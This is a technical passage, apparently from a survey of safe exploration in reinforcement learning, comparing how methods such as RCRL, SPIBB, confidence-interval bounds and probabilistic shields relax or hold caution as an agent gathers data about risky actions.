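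Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, reverse the sign to get R-MIN, which gives every rarely tried pair the lowest possible value so that the agent avoids it. They compare R-MIN with SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), which starts from an existing controller, the baseline, and a fixed record of what happened under it. Where the record contains enough trials of an action, the new policy can change how often it takes that action, and elsewhere it copies the baseline. An RCRL agent has no baseline to copy, so it cannot simply wait for a count to be reached.

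Scholl and colleagues chose low thresholds. After searching for the best settings on two benchmarks, they used 3 trials for R-MIN on both, and 10 on one and 7 on the other for SPIBB. Three safe trials would be very weak evidence against a 1% risk of disaster, but these methods protect the new policy's average return, and a few trials can be enough to tell a good action from a poor one. Someone has to relate a count threshold to a risk limit before it can be used to judge safety.

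A softer version of SPIBB replaces the step with a budget. In each state, the designer allows a total change of ε from the baseline, after weighting the change in each action's probability by an error term proportional to 1/√n(s,a). Four times as many trials therefore allow twice as large a change. The error term also depends on a parameter δ, and the formal guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Tuning for performance gave δ = 1, at which the guarantee holds with probability at least zero. The theorem then guarantees nothing, as when C falls to 0, but the method is still cautious in practice because the weights still shrink as the count grows.

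RCRL's predecessor relaxed its restrictions according to how actions ranked by risk. Hasanbeig and colleagues sorted the actions in a state by estimated risk, discarded any above a critical probability, and allowed only the safest one on the first visit. The number allowed then grew with visits to the state until all the remaining actions were available. They noted that this number could grow in steps, so that the agent could reach the full list in finitely many visits. But a ranking doesn't show how much the risks differ, so the second-safest action becomes available on schedule whether its estimated risk is 2% or 80%, provided that it is under the critical probability, which they set at 82% for the bridge. RCRL avoids this by comparing each action's risk with a limit and a margin.

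### A schedule that ends in optimism

Song and colleagues test a gradual schedule directly against fixed levels. Their agent works in stretches of random length, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and at the start of stretch k it values each state-action pair at the quantile

max{1 − δ × r × ln(2k)/√k, floor}

Here r is the number of times the agent has tried the pair divided by the average count over all pairs, and δ sets the strength of the early caution. With δ = 1 and a floor of 0.2, a pair with an average count is at the 20th percentile in stretch 10, the 47th in stretch 100 and the 76th in stretch 1,000.

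RCRL relaxes only until it is neutral about uncertainty, whereas Song and colleagues' agent continues past the middle of the posterior and becomes optimistic. Their floor limits how pessimistic the agent can be at the start, while a floor on C(n) limits how careless it can become by the end. Their schedule also treats rarely tried pairs in the opposite way to RCRL. In stretch 100, a pair with a tenth of the average count is already at the 95th percentile, so the agent is most optimistic about the pairs it has tried least.

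The schedule clearly helped in RiverSwim, where the agent must move along a chain of states to reach a distant reward. On the ten-state chain, agents with the quantile fixed at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 all stayed near the start, while the agent with the schedule spent much more time near the far end. In a second environment, a slippery grid with a shortcut that dropped the agent into a hole 70% or 90% of the time, a fixed quantile of 0.3 generally lost less reward than the less cautious 0.5, but the most cautious setting, 0.1, sometimes lost more than 0.3.

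These results support Mitta and colleagues' claim that permanent caution can stop an agent from learning, but they provide little evidence about accidents. Song and colleagues distinguish their work from safe exploration because the risk they consider comes from the agent's poor estimates, not from dangers in the environment. They measure lost reward, and their agent could climb out of the holes. Early caution also increases their bound on the total loss, through a term that grows in proportion to δ.

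### Which visits to count

RCRL's required confidence depends on n(s), so it relaxes for every action in a state at once. Using n(s,a) instead would defeat the purpose of the second relaxation. If the test blocks an action, the agent doesn't take it, so n(s,a) stays at zero and the required confidence stays at C(0).

An untried action whose prior contains 98 imaginary safe trials has an estimated risk of 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.99 percentage points. If the risk limit is 2%, the action fails at C = 0.95, because the estimate plus its safety margin is 5.3%. Under the hyperbolic rule with n(s), the action passes after the agent has visited the state 89 times, even though it took other actions each time. With n(s,a), the action never passes unless the agent is forced to take it. Using n(s) solves this problem, but it does so by relaxing the standard for actions the agent has learned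 nothing about.

Neither count covers the later states that also affect the risk. A robot that moves up 100 times from a square on the bridge grid lands about 96 times where it meant to go and about once on each of the squares it can slip to. Earlier work on soft SPIBB assumed that the expected uncertainty at the next state-action pair is at most a constant multiple of the uncertainty at the current one. Scholl and colleagues prove that no such constant holds in general. They consider a state with a single action that leads to one of N end states with equal probability. The average error term at the end states is at least √N times the error term at the start, so it is at least twice as large with four end states, and N can be any number.

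The obvious remedy is to use the lowest count along the path, meaning the smallest n(s,a) among the moves that enter the risk calculation. In the two-step example, the robot's 8 trials at the exposed square left a standard deviation of 1.8 points that practice at the first move could not remove. After a million visits to the starting square, the hyperbolic rule would give a margin of less than 0.02 points using n(s), but 4.9 points using the lowest count, which is 8.

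RCRL's standard deviation includes the uncertainty about later moves, but k multiplies it, so that uncertainty drops out of the test as k approaches zero. Using the lowest count keeps this uncertainty in the test but can be far too strict. A square that the robot reaches once in a thousand moves would hold the required confidence near its maximum for thousands of visits, even if it contributed almost nothing to the risk. A designer could reasonably ignore moves below some small probability when taking the minimum.

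### The parallel with exploration rates

C(n) resembles many quantities in reinforcement learning that decay with visits, such as the exploration rate ε. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the one it currently rates highest. *Efficient Exploration* gives two conditions on how ε may fall, called GLIE (greedy in the limit with infinite exploration). In any state the agent visits infinitely often, it must try every action infinitely often, and its behaviour must become purely greedy in the limit.

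Setting ε = c/n(s), with c between 0 and 1, satisfies both. The rate tends to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the random actions never stop. They do become rare. With c = 0.5, the agent takes about four in its first 1,000 visits to a state and between three and four more in the next 999,000. If ε fell as 1/n², the sum would be finite, and the agent would eventually take its last random action, perhaps before it had found the best action.

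The Robbins–Monro conditions do the same for step sizes, which determine how far each new observation moves a running estimate. The step sizes must add up to infinity so that the estimate can recover from any starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum so that the noise dies out. A step size of 1/n meets both conditions, but the constant 0.85 that Mitta and colleagues used for the reward estimates on the bridge does not meet the second.

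Each of these pairs of conditions limits both how fast and how slowly a quantity can fall. If it falls too fast, the agent is stuck with its early mistakes, and if it falls too slowly, the quantity never settles. The conditions on C(n) set neither limit, so a curve can satisfy them whether it reaches 1% after three visits or after a billion. C(n) also doesn't appear in the convergence theorem for RCRL's risk estimates.

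Lowering ε makes the agent take fewer chances, but lowering the required confidence C makes it take more. Lowering C too quickly may therefore cause an accident from which the agent cannot recover, whereas lowering ε too slowly loses some reward that the agent can earn back.

Exploration bonuses resemble the margin more closely, since they too add a multiple of the uncertainty to an estimate. One of the methods in *Efficient Exploration*, MBIE-EB, adds β/√n(s,a) to an action's value and keeps β constant. Another, UCB1, chooses among actions in a single state and adds √(2 ln n / n(a)), where n is the total number of choices made and n(a) is the number of times it has picked that action. Its multiplier, √(2 ln n), rises from 3.0 after 100 choices to 4.3 after 10,000. Both methods come with proofs about how much the agent loses while learning. In both, visits to an action shrink its bonus by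 reducing the uncertainty, while the multiplier stays constant or grows.

### The function RCRL used

Since the theory doesn't determine how fast C(n) should fall, the choice has to come from experiments. Mitta and colleagues list C(n) among the inputs to their algorithm. They report the priors, risk limits, horizon, learning rate, discount factor and run length for their experiments, but not C(n). The shorter conference version also omits it, and neither version reports a run that varies it. Both refer readers to a code repository for instructions on running the experiments.

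The omission makes their results harder to interpret. In one setting, the robot had an uninformative prior and a risk limit of 33%. When the robot is beside a single deadly square, an untried action has an estimated first-step risk of 20%, with a standard deviation of 16.3 points. The action passes only when C is below about 0.39. Under the hyperbolic rule, C falls that far after 145 visits to the robot's current square, but it would take only 15 visits if the curve fell ten times as fast. The 54.2 failures that Mitta and colleagues report for this setting could therefore be due to the prior, the risk limit or the unstated curve, and separating these effects would require runs that change only C(n).

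## Holding confidence fixed while data narrow the risk bound

A designer can avoid choosing C(n) by keeping the required confidence fixed, for example at 95%. The agent still grows less cautious, but only because more data bring the upper bound on an action's risk closer to the estimated risk. Most such methods take the bound from a confidence interval rather than a posterior. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever that value is, so its guarantee doesn't depend on a prior.

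### Two bounds on a single risk

Suppose an agent has taken an action n times, and the observed rate of harm is p̂. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true rate p exceeds p̂ by t or more:

Pr(p ≥ p̂ + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted error rate δ and solving for t gives an upper bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

p ≤ p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

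For the action that has never caused harm, p̂ is zero, so with δ at 5% the bound falls to the 1% risk limit after 14,979 safe trials. A two-sided interval uses 2/δ instead of 1/δ.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) includes the square root in the formula for the width, but *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) omits it. Without the root, the action would pass after 150 safe trials. An action with a risk just above 1% has a 22% chance of getting through 150 trials without an accident, so the formula without the root can't give a 95% bound.

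The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of accidents. Its upper end is the largest risk at which so few accidents would still have a probability of at least δ. With no accidents in n trials, that risk solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so

p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, the bound reaches 1% after 299 safe trials. If one trial has caused harm, the agent needs 473 trials in total. After x accidents in n trials, the bound is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(x+1, n−x) distribution. This is the posterior of an agent that began with one imaginary accident and no imaginary safe trials. An agent with a uniform prior also begins with one imaginary safe trial, so it needs 298 real ones to be 95% sure that the risk is at most 1%. RCRL's test with C fixed at 0.95 needs 534.

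Hoeffding's bound takes 50 times as many trials as Clopper–Pearson because its width doesn't depend on the observed rate. It has to cover a true rate of 50%, where chance variation is greatest, even when the agent has seen no accidents. The gap widens as the limit gets stricter. Halving the limit to 0.5% doubles the number of safe trials Clopper–Pearson needs, to 598, and quadruples the number Hoeffding needs, to 59,915. In experiments in *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024), better statistical methods reduced the number of samples needed to analyse an unknown MDP by up to two orders of magnitude.

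### Being right about every transition

An agent that looks several steps ahead needs more than one transition probability. It can store them in an interval MDP, which gives each probability as an interval, and compute the highest risk consistent with all the intervals. The result is reliable only if every interval used in the calculation contains the true probability. If each of 1,000 intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true probability, about 50 may miss it.

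The usual remedy is to use the union bound, under which the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the intervals' error rates. The designer therefore divides the 5% by 1,000 and builds each interval with an error rate of 0.005%. The action in the example then needs 986 safe trials, only 3.3 times as many as at a 5% error rate, because the number of trials grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

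The slippery bridge grid has 2,000 state-action pairs with up to five outcomes each. Splitting the error over 10,000 transitions raises the requirement to 1,215 safe trials per action. Mitta and colleagues' robot made at most 600,000 moves in 1,500 episodes, an average of at most 300 per state-action pair, so it couldn't have established a 1% limit everywhere by this method.

The union bound is only slightly conservative here. If the 1,000 intervals were independent, each could have an error rate of 0.00513% instead of 0.005%. The intervals have to be wider because they must all be correct at once. A designer can reduce this widening by leaving out transitions that don't affect safety, or by pooling data from squares where the ice is known to be equally slippery.

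The designer divides the error rate by the number of transitions. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, give Hoeffding's formula correctly but then divide the width of the interval by that number instead. Taken literally, this would make each of 1,000 intervals 1,000 times narrower, when at 95% confidence they should be about 1.7 times wider.

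### Checking more than once

Another problem arises when the agent keeps checking its data and acts as soon as an action passes. Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding bounds hold for a number of trials fixed in advance. Bongers describes a player who compares two strategies for a grid game using a friend's records, finds that the strategies' intervals overlap, and collects more games until the intervals separate. The sample size then depends on the results, so the intervals' coverage is no longer guaranteed.

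The same thing happens with an action whose true risk is just above 1%. Its chance of passing the Clopper–Pearson test with 299 clean trials is a little under 5%, as intended. But if the agent survives accidents and keeps trying, the action can still pass at trial 473 with one accident, or at trial 628 with two. The chance that it has passed by trial 628 is 9.3%, and this keeps rising with further trials. If the agent permanently rejected every action after its first accident, the action could pass only at trial 299, and the error rate would stay below 5%.

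Kueffner and colleagues prove that this failure can be certain. For any interval that contains the observed rate and narrows at the usual 1/√n, there are transition probabilities and error rates for which the interval, if checked forever, will exclude the true value at some point with probability one. They argue that this invalidates the correctness proofs of most earlier methods that alternate between sampling an MDP and recomputing its intervals, including Suilen and colleagues' method. However, they could not find a case in which implementations based on Hoeffding's bound failed reliably, because that bound is so wide.

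The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, however often the agent checks. One way to build it is to split the error rate again, this time over checks. If check i gets a share of 6/(π²i²), the shares add up to 1 over infinitely many checks. If the agent checks after every trial, the action in the example passes after about 1,840 safe trials. If the agent checks only when the number of trials has doubled, the action passes after 1,024.

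The share of the error probability given to each check must not shrink too fast. If an agent checked at regular intervals and halved the share each time, its bound would never converge, because the smaller shares would widen the bound as fast as new data narrowed it. Kueffner and colleagues prove this for every confidence interval that narrows at the usual rate.

Splitting the error over checks is also wasteful, since consecutive checks use nearly the same data. The Beta test, one of the methods that Kueffner and colleagues adapt, avoids this by comparing two explanations of the agent's record. In the first, the risk has a fixed value q, and in the second, every risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the outset. The probability of n safe trials is (1 − q)ⁿ under the first explanation and 1/(n+1) under the second. The agent rules out q once the second probability is more than 1/δ times the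 first, or 20 times at 95% confidence. If q is the true risk, the ratio of the second probability to the first has an average of 1 at every n, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. In the example, the agent can rule out all risks above 1% after 984 safe trials.

| What the 95% covers | Bound | Safe trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| One action, one check | Clopper–Pearson | 299 |
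| One action, one check | Hoeffding | 14,979 |
| 1,000 transitions, one check | Clopper–Pearson | 986 |
| One action, a check after every trial | Beta test | 984 |
| 1,000 transitions, a check after every trial | Beta test | 1,728 |

The best of Kueffner and colleagues' methods tests bounds on the expected value of an action directly, so it doesn't have to split the error among the action's outcomes. On a set of standard MDP benchmarks, it needed about a fiftieth of the samples that an earlier sound method did.

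Bounds that are valid at all times require the margin multiplier to grow with n. This multiplier is the margin divided by 0.5/√n, which is the largest standard deviation the observed rate of harm can have. For a single check with a one-sided Hoeffding bound, the multiplier is 2.4 at any n. If the agent checks after every trial and splits the error as above, it is 5.0 after 100 trials and 6.6 after 10,000. The growth can be much slower, since the best possible sequences add only a term in log log n, but it never stops. The margin still shrinks, because √n grows faster than the multiplier. Under RCRL with the hyperbolic C(n), the multiplier instead falls from 0.95 after 100 trials to 0.10 after 10,000.

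An agent that checks its data repeatedly has more chances to be misled, so it needs a slightly larger multiplier to keep the same guarantee. C(n) lowers the multiplier instead, and the statistics of repeated checking give no reason to do so.

### Intervals that narrow too quickly

Linearly updating intervals (LUI) are a cheaper alternative. The designer gives each transition a prior interval and a strength n₀, which is the number of imaginary trials behind it. If the transition then occurs x times in N real trials, each end P of the interval moves to

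(n₀P + x) / (n₀ + N)

Suilen and colleagues, who introduced this method for learning MDPs, use two strengths, 5 and 10, and a prior interval from 0.01% to 99.99%. The weaker strength applies when new data fall outside the current interval, so that a mistaken interval can move quickly and even widen. It applies in the example when every trial is safe, because the observed frequency of the safe outcome is then 100%. The upper end for harm, which is calculated without a confidence level, is close to 5/(5 + N), so the action passes after 495 safe trials. With a strength of 1, it would pass after 99.

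The width of a LUI interval falls as 1/N, but the sampling error in the observed rate falls only as 1/√N. With enough data, the interval becomes narrower than the error it is supposed to cover. Suppose an action's true risk is 4% and the agent updates the prior interval once, on 10,000 trials. The interval is then 0.1 percentage points wide, while the observed rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The interval contains the true risk only about 20% of the time. About 31% of the time, its upper end falls below the true risk.

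LUI therefore resembles RCRL more than it resembles Clopper–Pearson. The gap between the observed rate and the interval's upper end shrinks as 1/N, just as RCRL's margin does when C falls as 1/n. The confidence warranted in the interval falls as the visit count grows, although the designer never chose a schedule for it.

This has often been good enough in experiments. Suilen and colleagues compared LUI with Hoeffding intervals, point estimates and an established exploration algorithm on tasks that included a slippery grid, a betting game and an aircraft avoiding a collision. LUI was the first to find an optimal policy in every environment. They also checked whether each policy performed at least as well in the real environment as in the learned model's worst case. Policies from the interval methods usually did, while point estimates were particularly likely to overestimate performance.

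*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) also describes LUI as tighter in practice but without a guarantee that the learned model includes the true one. Its experiments set the prior strength to zero, so under the update rule both ends of the interval equal the point estimate x/N as soon as any data arrive.

### A shield built from intervals

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed-confidence intervals to build a shield, a component that blocks actions judged too risky and lets the learner choose among the rest. The method first draws a set number of samples from every state-action pair in a simulator. It then computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition, using the union bound to split a total error rate of 5% among the intervals. These intervals define a robust MDP, a model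 that allows a set of possible transition probabilities for each action. The method treats this model as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary chooses the most harmful probabilities in the set.

The designer states the safety requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on sequences of events. One such requirement is that an agent that touches a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for the next step. The designer also sets p, the largest acceptable probability of violating the requirement. Unlike RCRL's risk limit, which applies to each decision separately, p covers the entire run.

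For each state, the method computes an upper bound β on the chance of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible and the adversary acts as harmfully as possible. The calculation resembles RCRL's look-ahead, but it has no fixed horizon and uses the most harmful probabilities instead of the average ones. If β in the starting state is above p, the method cannot build a shield. Otherwise, the agent starts with a violation budget of p. At each step it picks an action, or a random mixture of actions, and assigns a new budget to every state that might come next. Each state's budget must be at least its β, and the average of the new budgets under the worst probabilities must not exceed the current budget.

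Suppose the robot on the ice has a budget of 5%. It is considering a move that leads either to an exposed square with a β of 10% or to a clear square with a β of 1%. The interval for reaching the exposed square runs from 10% to 20%. The shield assumes 20%, so the move requires a budget of at least

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

and the robot may take it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' implementation spreads the remaining 2.2 points evenly over the next states. The robot continues with a budget of 12.2% if it lands on the exposed square and 3.2% if it lands on the clear one, and the worst-case average of the two is again 5%. A robot that has been lucky thus has less left to spend, which keeps the total risk of the journey under control.

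The first two of their four theorems concern the robust MDP. An agent that obeys the shield always has a permitted choice, and its probability of a violation stays at or below p for every set of probabilities in the model. The shield is also close to the least restrictive one possible, in that any safe policy has a permitted counterpart that earns almost as much reward, or just as much if β is exact.

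The other two theorems extend these results to the real environment. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they do with probability at least 95%, every policy the shield permits is safe there too. This probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee covers both training and later use. PAC means that a bound computed from finite data holds with at least a stated probability. The fourth theorem bounds the reward lost to the shield, and the bound tightens as the intervals narrow. For undiscounted rewards, however, the bound contains a constant whose general estimate grows exponentially with the number of states, so on a grid of 225 squares a designer can conclude from it that more data will help but not usefully estimate how much.

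The shield may use a simplified state that omits details irrelevant to safety, but this near-optimality result also requires that the history of simplified states and actions determine the full state. The Pacman test meets this condition because the route taken determines which coins are left. In one of the two media-streaming tests, the simplified state omits a data buffer that fills and empties at random, so the near-optimality result doesn't apply, though the safety guarantee still does.

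### What the shield experiments can establish

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on two versions each of media streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pacman. They compared four shields: one with the true probabilities, one built on point estimates, and two based on intervals, one of which also had to learn which transitions were possible. The number of samples ranged from 10 to 20,000 per state-action pair.

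The point-estimate shields often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently failed to meet the safety requirement because a point estimate can miss a real risk. If an action's true risk is 5%, ten samples contain no accident about 60% of the time, and the point estimate is then zero. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound for those samples is 26%. A learner that seeks reward will also tend to find such mistakes, because taking a dangerous shortcut that looks safe can raise its reward.

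The interval-based shields met the required safety level in every test where Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could build them. With few samples they were overcautious, and the agents earned less. As samples accumulated, rewards rose towards those earned under the shield that used the true probabilities. On the slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no policy could satisfy the requirement in the worst case, so no shield could be built. A designer who kept drawing samples until a shield became possible would need intervals valid at all times to keep the 95% guarantee, because they would be checking repeatedly.

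These safety results come from 15 evaluation episodes per configuration, averaged over three random seeds. By the same arithmetic as the 299 trials, 15 episodes without a violation exclude only violation rates above about 18% at 95% confidence. Pooling the three seeds would lower this bound to 6.4%, if it is fair to treat three separately trained agents as one. These bounds are low enough for the tests in which p was 50%, but too high to confirm the 5% limit in ordinary Pacman or the 1% limit in the test with the medic, where confidence in the shield has to come from the theorem.

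A few violations in the experiments can show that a point-estimate shield is unsafe, because an agent with a true violation rate of 5% would have three or more violations in 15 episodes less than 4% of the time. But 15 episodes without a violation show little about whether an interval-based shield is safe.

The simulator matters more than the size of the test. The method draws all its samples from the simulator before the agent starts to learn, with no restriction on which actions it tries. On the grid with bombs, 20,000 samples for each of 1,125 state-action pairs would amount to 22.5 million moves, many of them next to a bomb. The guarantee begins only after this sampling. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that data from earlier runs could serve instead, but those runs must already have included the dangerous actions. If the real ice is more slippery than the simulated ice, even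 narrow intervals describe the wrong environment.

### A fixed attitude to risk that matters less over time

A designer can also hold caution fixed within a Bayesian method. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) have an agent value each action by its conditional value at risk, which is its average result over the worst part of the posterior. A risk level α sets the size of that part. At α = 0.9, the agent averages over the worst 10% of the possibilities it still considers, and at α = 0 it averages over all of them.

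Their main theorem describes how far such an agent underestimates the value of a policy once it has a large number of transitions, N. The average shortfall is proportional to

φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / ((1 − α)√N)

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal curve. The part that depends on α acts as a margin multiplier. It is 0.80 at α = 0.5, 1.75 at α = 0.9 and 2.67 at α = 0.99. The designer never changes it, yet the difference between a mildly and a severely cautious agent shrinks tenfold whenever the data increase a hundredfold.

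Song and colleagues' result for a fixed quantile has the same 1/√N rate. Wang and Zhou also derive the limiting distribution of the error. This distribution matched simulations on a slippery 16-square grid based on *Frozen Lake*.

The theorem assumes that every action the policy uses keeps receiving a steady share of the data, which a cautious agent may not supply. Wang and Zhou's experiments show this effect. In a problem with ten options whose rewards depended on the circumstances, agents with α at 0.9 had lost the least reward after about 50,000 choices but the most after 200,000. Agents with α at 0.5 or 0.8 did better in the long run than Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on a single random draw from the posterior.

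On the frozen lake, the best α depended on how hard it was to climb out of a hole. Of the four levels tested, 0.99 did best when 10% of attempts to climb out succeeded, and 0.8 did best when 60% or 80% did. At those higher rates, falling in was a minor setback that also taught the agent how easily it could escape. Like Song and colleagues' experiments, these measured lost reward, and every hole had a way out. They therefore offer little guidance on deadly squares, except that the case for strong caution was greater when mistakes did more harm.

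### Gains and costs on each side

With confidence fixed at 95%, an action that passes on its thousandth visit has met the same standard of evidence as one that passes on its tenth. Under the hyperbolic C(n), the clean action passes after 172 trials, while Clopper–Pearson requires 299. An action with a true risk of 2%, twice the limit, has a 3.1% chance of a clean record over 172 trials and a 0.24% chance over 299.

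Confidence intervals also protect the agent from a bad prior, though using them is a separate choice from keeping C fixed. An agent that starts with a Beta(1, 99) prior is 95% sure that the risk is below 1% after 200 safe trials, whereas Clopper–Pearson requires 299, whatever the designer believed beforehand. But confidence intervals also exclude good prior knowledge, so a designer who knows from similar robots that the action is safe has to collect the evidence again or find a justified way to count the old trials.

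The main drawback is the amount of data required, and collecting it outside a simulator is itself risky. An action with a true risk of 0.1%, one-tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of causing at least one accident over 299 trials. Over the 986 trials that a 1,000-transition guarantee requires, the chance is 63%, so an agent that applied this stricter test in the real world would probably have an accident while establishing that the action was acceptable. RCRL's 172 trials reduce the chance to 16%, but they support a weaker conclusion.

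Suilen et al. and Kueffner et al. avoid this problem by letting their agents explore optimistically and restart at will, and Hamel-De le Court et al. avoid it by using a simulator. Unlike these three methods, RCRL has to gather its evidence safely from the agent's first step, so a direct comparison of accident counts would favour methods whose early accidents were not counted.

The two approaches differ most over an action the agent has never taken. With no trials, a confidence interval for the action's risk runs from 0 to 100%, and experience with other actions in the same state does not narrow it. The falling C(n) lets an RCRL agent begin, but the agent has to trust its prior. Under a fixed confidence level, an agent without a simulator or earlier records has to get its first trials by some rule outside the safety test.

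## Choosing an action when several, or none, pass the safety test

The safety test divides the actions in a state into allowed and blocked ones, but the agent still has to pick one. If several actions pass, it needs a way to choose among them. If none pass, it needs a fallback, because even staying put is risky on slippery ground.

### One turn of the decision loop

RCRL uses two learners. The first uses Q-learning to estimate the long-run reward of each action, ignoring safety. The second keeps the transition counts, runs the safety test, and gives the first a list of allowed actions.

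Suppose the robot stands directly below a deadly square. It has the third prior from the bridge experiment, which is equivalent to 100 imaginary visits per action, and a risk limit of 2%. It has been on this square 100 times, so under the hyperbolic C(n) the margin multiplier k is 0.95. Counting only the risk of the next step, the test gives these results:

| Action | Times taken | Accidents | Estimated risk | Risk plus margin | Result |
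|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 96% | 97.9% | Blocked |
| Stay | 40 | 1 | 1.4% | 2.4% | Blocked |
| Left | 60 | 0 | 0.6% | 1.2% | Allowed |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 1.9% | Allowed |
| Down | 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 1.9% | Allowed |

The reward learner then chooses among left, right and down. Mitta and colleagues use a softmax rule, which picks each allowed action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated long-run reward and T is a temperature setting. If left has a value of 0.3 and the two untried actions still have their initial value of 0, a temperature of 0.1 gives left a 91% chance and the others 4.5% each. At a temperature of 0.01, the robot would almost never try right or down.

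Lowering the required confidence therefore only makes an untried action available. Whether the robot takes it depends on the temperature, and a suitable one is hard to find on this grid. With a discount factor of 0.9, a useful step at the start of the 22-step route is worth about 0.109, and a wasted step about 0.098. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot would be only 12% more likely to choose the useful step than the wasted one. A much lower temperature would send it straight to the goal, but would also stop it from trying newly allowed actions once it had found any route that worked.

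The softmax rule ignores risk, so it doesn't favor an allowed action with a 1.2% risk over one with a 1.9% risk. If the quickest route runs beside the deadly squares, the reward learner will tend to keep the robot close to its risk limit.

After the move, the agent updates its transition counts and shifts the action's Q-value towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, even if that best action is blocked. Untried actions on the grid have a value of zero, so including them does no harm. But an action blocked after an accident, such as staying put in the example, keeps its earlier Q-value, which can continue to attract the robot to a square where it is no longer allowed to take that action.

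### Taking the action with the least estimated risk

If the risk limit in the example were 0.5%, all five actions would fail. RCRL would then allow only the action with the lowest estimated risk, which here is "left". It uses the softmax rule only to break ties. Mitta and colleagues call this "safety mode", and it lasts until the agent reaches a state where some action passes the test.

The fallback compares estimated risks without their margins, so a bad prior can mislead the agent when the situation is most dangerous. If one of the 60 moves to the left had caused an accident, left would have an estimated risk of 1.25%. The fallback would then switch to right or down, each with an estimated risk of 1%, although the robot has never tried either and both estimates come entirely from the prior.

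The fallback also sets no upper limit on risk. If the safest action has an estimated risk of 30%, the agent takes it. When the potential harm is unbounded, abstaining or asking for help may be better. The fallback can also keep an agent repeating the same action, because an action that has turned out well once looks safer than the alternatives from then on.

In return, it requires no advance knowledge beyond what RCRL already uses for its safety test.

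### Allowing every action close to the safest

A probabilistic shield avoids an empty list by judging actions relative to one another. Jansen and colleagues allow an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action

where δ lies between 0 and 1. The safest action always passes. At δ = 1 the agent may take only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it may take any.

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 1%, the limit is 2%, and if it has a risk of 20%, the limit is 40%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any. The shield therefore allows more risk in states where even the safest action is risky. Jansen and colleagues considered an absolute limit, but noted that it could leave a state with no allowed action.

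Their shield needs a model of the environment. For Pacman, they recorded how often ghosts moved in each direction in small mazes and used these frequencies to compute the risk over the next ten steps. They chose a finite horizon partly because errors in the model build up as the agent looks further ahead. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games won from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, it raised the share only from 1% to 7%, because ten steps of warning weren't enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

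The shield can also relax during a run. If the agent stops making progress, the shield lowers δ slightly to allow more actions, then restores δ once progress resumes. RCRL's C(n), by contrast, falls with every visit, whether or not the agent is stuck, and never rises again.

### Risk that builds up over a run

Neither of these rules accounts for the risks the agent has already taken. Suppose a robot has to make two moves with a total risk of at most 10%, and each time it can choose an action with a 4% risk or one with a 6% risk. Taking the riskier action once gives a total risk of 9.8%, but taking it twice gives 11.6%, so whether it should be allowed on the second move depends on the first. A probabilistic shield with δ = 0.6 allows the riskier action both times.

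*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a similar example. It also proves that even a shield that remembers the past can't both guarantee safety and allow every safe policy. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, and in each room it can choose certain harm or none. The limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that chooses harm only in the first room stays within the limit, but one that chooses harm in both rooms exceeds it. When the agent picks the harmful action in the first room, it could be following either policy, so the shield has to block some safe policies or allow some unsafe ones.

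Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' violation budget deals with this because the agent must divide it between the two rooms before knowing which one it will enter.

Heck and colleagues give other partial solutions. For a pessimistic shield, they assume that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible in the situations it did not reach. In their experiments, this shield was no more permissive than one that allows no added risk. For an optimistic shield, they assume the safest behaviour elsewhere. The shield adds up the extra risk the agent takes and, once the total exceeds the limit, allows only the safest actions. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and has a weaker guarantee.

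A third design becomes more permissive with experience. It processes the agent's choices one by one, from a log or during a run, and adds each to the permitted set if total risk stays within the limit. This experience shows which of the many safe policies the agent tends to follow. It doesn't reduce uncertainty about the environment, because the transition probabilities are known from the start. The main drawback is that a permissive shield can require a very large record of choices.

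### Handing over to a known safe policy

A designer may already have a safe policy that performs poorly, for example one trained in a simulator. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use such a policy as the fallback in their method, SOOPER. They measure safety by a cost that the agent incurs at each step, discounted like a reward, and set a budget d for the expected total cost of an episode.

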